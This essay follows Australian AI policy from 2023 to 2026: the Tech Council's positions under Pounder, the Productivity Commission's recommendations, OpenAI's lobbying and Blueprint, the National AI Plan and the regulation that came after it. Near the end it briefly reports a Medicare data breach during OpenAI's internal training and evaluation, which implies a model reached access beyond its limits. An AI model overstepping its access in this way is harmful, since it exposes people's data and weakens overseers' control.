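| Help for regulators | A body of experts | Cooperation with the new AI Safety Institute |
| Foreign rules | Shared technical standards | As few extra Australian requirements as possible |
| Privacy law | Out of date | A broad duty to handle data fairly, in place of detailed principles |
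| Copyright law | More consultation on reform | Three years of monitoring before any review |

The Council and the Commission differed most on copyright. The Council had complained that Australian copyright law was among the strictest in the world, while the Commission thought it was too early to change the law. The Commission was slightly more open to an AI act than the Council, since it kept one as a last resort.

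This similarity is not evidence that the Council influenced the Commission, because the Commission had published its own research on AI regulation in early 2024 and many business groups made similar arguments. In 2025 the Council, under new leadership, told the Commission that mandatory rules should wait for the gap analyses.

Nor does the likeness show that Pounder endorsed the pause. No public comment by her on it has come to light.

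### The objections to waiting

Many people who responded to the interim report thought that AI was developing too quickly for the government to wait. The Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, agreed with them, though it shared most of the Commission's views. Its *Harnessing data and digital technology* supported the gap analyses and opposed a comprehensive AI act, but rejected the pause because of the pace of change.

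The Commission replied that applying existing laws properly was also urgent, and that gap analyses would improve any later rules. The point about quality is fair, but it does not address the concern about delay. By December 2025 the Commission knew of three completed reviews, by the health department, the medical regulator and Treasury. The Commission had held up the medical regulator's review as a model for other agencies, but in many of its findings the regulator called for more review and consultation.

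The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, told the Productivity Commission that, to save time, the government should carry out a quick, high-level gap analysis while continuing to work on the guardrails. The Commission objected that officials would then design the guardrails without knowing how they fitted with other laws. That objection would hold if the design were already fixed, but officials could have used the early findings to revise the guardrails before Parliament voted on them, which seems a reasonable compromise.

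Researchers at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society objected that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply to them without an overarching AI law. A rejected job applicant, for instance, may have a right to sue for discrimination but no way to find out how the software ranked her. The Commission answered that liability problems vary, and that one set of guardrails would be unnecessary in some cases and inadequate in others. Still, a duty to keep records would help the job applicant, a patient and a borrower in the same way.

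The Commission advised that Australia should usually be a "regulation-taker", adopting international rules instead of inventing its own. Australia would first have to choose whose rules to take. The Commission's survey of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, found that places with broad AI laws produced about 35% of the group's output, places with narrow laws produced 16%, and those that had passed none produced 49%. Foreign rules may also overlook local concerns, such as the use of First Nations art to train AI without the artists' permission, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had raised in 2024. The Commission responded that Australia should press its interests in international forums while the rules were still being developed.

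The Commission released its final report on 19 December 2025, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*. It no longer recommended a pause, presumably because the government had dropped the mandatory guardrails earlier that month. It kept the other two recommendations and named the EU's AI Act and the guardrails as the kind of regulation to leave until last. It praised the guardrails as voluntary guidance, especially for small businesses without a formal way to manage risk, and accepted that some harms might eventually need AI-specific legislation.

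## The National AI Plan and her work for OpenAI

When Pounder took the policy job at OpenAI in mid-2025, she told Capital Brief that she was excited because it was "such a momentous time for Australia". She also called for decision makers to be able to question the company. Apart from the interview, the main evidence of her work for OpenAI is a set of emails and briefing papers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released in 2026 under freedom-of-information law.

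### The released emails

Pounder's name first appears on a list of people due to meet Tim Ayres, the industry minister, at 8am on 30 June 2025. The list gives her role as "Policy at OpenAI" and also includes the company's chief economist and its head of policy for Asia-Pacific, Sandy Kunvatanagarn. The readable parts of the release don't confirm that Pounder attended or record what she said.

By August Pounder was writing to ministers' offices herself. On 22 August she told Ayres's office in confidence that OpenAI planned to open an Australian office, and asked whether Ayres would like to comment. On 23 October she sent the government a brief on protections for ChatGPT users under 18. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages, move anyone who seemed to be under 18 to a restricted version, and let parents set hours when a teenager could not use ChatGPT. Pounder offered a fuller briefing from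 the company's product safety team. In early December she sent several ministers' offices the drafts and running order for the launch of OpenAI for Australia, a package of investment and training.

These messages are mostly practical. In the ones that officials left readable, Pounder never argues for or against an AI act, mandatory guardrails or any other rule. But her job may have been larger than "policy liaison", as Capital Brief described it. In November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote to Kevin Rudd, Australia's ambassador in Washington, and named Pounder among four colleagues "driving much of the Australia portfolio".

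Officials withheld dozens of pages, mostly under exemptions for confidential or commercially valuable information. Pounder arranged to meet the office of Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister and her former business partner, on 17 November, two weeks before the National AI Plan came out. The emails include the time of that meeting but not its subject. She does not mention AI law in the readable pages, but with these gaps the emails cannot show whether she ever discussed it with the government. Her last email in the release is dated 4 December 2025, so the release contains no information about her work in 2026.

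### What OpenAI asked of Australia

OpenAI set out its requests in an "Economic Blueprint", *AI in Australia* (2025), published in July. Kunvatanagarn signed the foreword, and the released emails do not show whether Pounder worked on the blueprint. Its ten recommendations included AI training for workers and students, tax incentives for businesses that adopt AI, easier government purchasing, and more data centres with affordable renewable power. None concerned an AI act or the mandatory guardrails, which were still government policy at the time.

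OpenAI listed a "need for clearer, common-sense rules" among the obstacles to adopting AI. To address it, OpenAI suggested strengthening the National AI Centre (the government body that helps businesses use AI) and making plans for adopting AI in fields such as health care, but neither suggestion was a rule. The Tech Council had been more specific in 2023 about what was unclear, including who in the supply chain was responsible for harm. A plan for adopting AI in hospitals would not settle whether the hospital or the developer was liable for a missed cancer.

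OpenAI's position on foreign rules was closer to the Council's. Both wanted Australia to share standards with other countries, and both cited Singapore as an example. But the Council had favoured global technical standards, mainly to help Australian companies sell abroad. OpenAI wanted Australia to become a regional hub that would process data for its neighbours, so it favoured common standards with Singapore, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. It also proposed "data embassies", secure arrangements under which Australian data centres would hold other countries' data. This plan would do more for a company that needs a great deal of computing power than for an Australian firm selling hiring software in Europe and the United States.

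The Blueprint's main economic figure, $115 billion a year by 2030, comes from the 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council, which OpenAI cites in a footnote. It is therefore not new evidence for the Council's estimate. OpenAI divides the total into $80 billion from higher productivity, $25 billion from better quality, $6 billion from new businesses and $4 billion from new jobs. The total is the top of the 2023 range and assumes rapid adoption, but OpenAI left out the lower figures and wrote that AI "is forecast to contribute" the full amount.

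### The break over copyright

In the Blueprint, OpenAI also asked Australia to "update and modernise copyright law to accelerate AI development". By then the Tech Council, under its new leadership, was campaigning for looser copyright rules for AI companies. Capital Brief's *Big Tech vs Little Tech rift threatens to erupt* reported that the campaign had reopened an argument about whether the Council represented Australian start-ups or large foreign companies.

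OpenAI then undercut one of the Council's main arguments, made in 2023 under Pounder, that tighter copyright combined with AI-specific rules could drive investment offshore. At the SXSW conference in Sydney in October 2025, someone asked Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, whether Australia might lose data centre investment if it did not allow fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a licence. He answered "No", according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI executive says it will invest in Australia*, and said the company would be in Australia "one way or the other".

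The break was limited, because Lehane did not withdraw the request for reform. Digital Watch's *Lehane backs OpenAI’s Australia presence as AI copyright debate heats up* reports that he linked fair use with the development of frontier AI. His answer was about data centres, many of which run models that developers have already trained elsewhere. Strict copyright law could still discourage companies from training models in Australia, which was the Council's other worry in 2023. But if OpenAI would build data centres there whether or not the law changes, the threat of losing them is a poor reason to change it. No comment from Pounder on Lehane's remarks has turned up.

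### What the government decided

The government published its *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) on 2 December 2025. Under the Plan, established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and each regulator stays responsible for its own field. The government will update laws or add "targeted" new ones where it finds a need. The Plan contains no standalone AI act. It also ended the proposal for mandatory guardrails, a decision that the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called "a major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*.

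The main new institution was an AI Safety Institute, with $29.9 million in funding according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025). It would test advanced models, study the harm AI causes in use, and advise ministers and regulators. The Plan gave it no power to fine a company or order one to hand over a model.

Under the Plan, an employer using the software from the earlier example, which ranks job applicants and marks down older women, would still be subject to discrimination law. The Institute could examine the model behind the software and warn the regulator about bias. But nobody could require the developer to test the software before selling it, unless an existing law required it or Parliament changed the law. The government said it was considering reforms on algorithmic bias but did not commit to any.

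| Issue | Tech Council, 2023 | OpenAI Blueprint, July 2025 | National AI Plan, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy-wide AI act | Opposed | Not among its ten requests | None |
| Gaps in the law | Targeted review and reform | Adoption plans for each sector | Regulators review their own fields; targeted new laws |
| Help for regulators | A body of experts | No specific proposal | AI Safety Institute |
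| Foreign rules | Global technical standards | Common standards in the Indo-Pacific | Work on global standards and interoperability |
| Privacy law | Out of date | More access to government data | Reform in progress, with no date |
| Copyright law | Consultation on reform | Update it to speed up AI development | Consultation, but no exception for data mining |

The Plan gave the Council nearly everything it had asked for under Pounder on the structure of the law. The government even used similar language, promising "risk-based protections that are proportionate, targeted and responsive". The Institute also resembles the expert body the Council had suggested, though testing models goes further than helping regulators interpret the law.

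The Plan did less to fix the gaps in existing laws than Pounder had called for in 2023. Her main example of an outdated law was privacy, but more than two years later the government could say only that the Attorney-General was working on a modern privacy act. This makes building on existing laws a less convincing policy, because one of the most important still needs an overhaul.

Responsibility along the supply chain also remained unsettled. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted that businesses were often unsure who would be liable, and promised to clarify how existing laws applied. This clarification would not create new duties for developers.

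Google had complained that Australia lacked a copyright exception for text and data mining, but the government ruled one out. The decision set back the Council's later campaign more than its 2023 position, because in 2023 it had asked only for more consultation, and the government was still consulting on other changes. OpenAI stayed despite the decision. Oliver Jay, one of its senior executives, said afterwards that the company wanted to "build alongside Australia", according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI wants to 'build alongside Australia' as it signals local expansion*.

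### Pounder's documented response

At 5.40pm on 1 December, a senior adviser to Ayres emailed Pounder the Plan, under embargo until 10am the next day. She replied six minutes later: "Thank you. Much appreciated. Will keep it under embargo." The emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources contain no other reaction from her.

She was thanking the adviser for the copy and had hardly had time to read it. The exchange is also not evidence that she helped write the Plan. Governments often give interested organisations early copies of documents, and by that evening it was too late to change much.

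Searches of the web and news coverage found no public reaction from Pounder to the Plan. She may have welcomed it, since it followed much of what she argued for in 2023, but she may also have had doubts about the delay on privacy or changed her mind about AI law since leaving the Council.

Within days, on 4 December, OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Australia without mentioning the Plan. The company had signed a memorandum of understanding with NEXTDC, an Australian data centre operator, to develop a large computing campus in western Sydney, where OpenAI intended to be one of the first customers. With Commonwealth Bank and the retail groups Coles and Wesfarmers, OpenAI would offer AI training to more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses. It also promised start-ups up to US$15,000 each in credits for using its models.

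The drafts Pounder sent to ministers' offices that week described an event at which ministers would join the announcement. The government was therefore preparing to appear with OpenAI in the same week it dropped the guardrails, some of which would have applied to OpenAI's models. That timing is a fair reason to want the withheld pages made public, though the readable emails contain no sign of a bargain between the government and OpenAI.

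### Support and criticism

The government said its approach would let it respond quickly to new harms, use regulators' existing knowledge, and offer businesses more certainty. Pollock (2025) reported support from industry in *National AI Plan introduced by govt, industry supportive of roadmap*. The Australian Computer Society (ACS), a professional body for technology workers, also welcomed the Plan's aims and national coordination, but in *Australia's New National AI Plan* (ACS, 2025) its chief executive asked for more investment in skills.

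Digital Rights Watch, a campaign group, thought the government had given in to large technology companies. Its *Media Release* (2025) approved of stronger regulators, privacy reform and a role for workers in decisions about AI, but called these "future aspirations rather than concrete commitments". The group wanted separate AI legislation that would apply before systems harmed people. Its complaint about aspirations is hard to dispute on privacy, but is less fair to the Plan as a whole, because the government had already made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and had enforceable online safety codes.

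Other critics were less concerned with regulation. In *National AI Plan a starting point for sovereign capability; decisive action needed* (2025), the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) objected that the government had not committed enough money to skills or to new AI industries. In *TIM AYRES’ EARLY CHRISTMAS PRESENT FOR THE UNIONS*, opposition spokesmen O’Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025) called the Plan incomplete and said that unions had written it. The Plan does promise to consult unions about AI at work, but it also promises to consult business, and industry groups had wanted its central decision on regulation.

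### The choice comes under pressure in 2026

The Safety Institute was due to start work in early 2026. By July the government had appointed the institute's general manager. Fraser (2026), a researcher at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, called the appointment an important milestone. Ministers were still promising only to consult on privacy reform.

The government changed course the same month, when Albanese, Ayres and Charlton announced the Australian Standards for AI in *AI in Australia's interests*. The Council had complained in 2023 that nobody coordinated AI policy, so the new Office of AI met one of its requests, though as part of a regime with binding standards. The Prime Minister also signalled stronger copyright protection for artists and the media, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

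News of the Medicare breach then emerged. Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI had learned of the breach in August, weeks before it told the government by emailing a publicly listed address. OpenAI said the model had not reached personal health records.

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Pounder had said when she took her job that she wanted this kind of direct questioning, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, went in his place. He apologised and said OpenAI would support tighter safety rules, including mandatory reporting of breaches. The company had not included such a requirement among its ten requests in the Blueprint. According to Pearlman, an August survey had found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a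 risk and 17% as an opportunity.

The breach exposed a weakness in leaving AI to the regulators of each sector. OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the breach had happened during internal training and evaluation, so medical, financial and consumer regulators had no product on the market to inspect. The Safety Institute could offer advice, but the Plan had not given it the power to make a developer report what its models had done.

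In November the government promised to fill that gap. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would be able to penalise AI companies that broke safety and security rules, refused independent checks of their models, or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. The Safety Institute would carry out the checks. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that developers would also have to assess risks, secure their models during development and use, and disclose their safety frameworks.

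A review by government agencies also recommended looking at a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Parliament could add that offence to existing criminal law, which is how the Council had said in 2023 that it wanted to fix gaps. The separate regulator is harder to reconcile with the Council's case against a single AI regulator.

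The November proposals brought back some of the duties in the abandoned guardrails, including risk management and testing, but only for frontier developers. An employer that uses software to rank job applicants would still be regulated mainly by the older laws. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, asked where the government would find people who could test the most advanced models.
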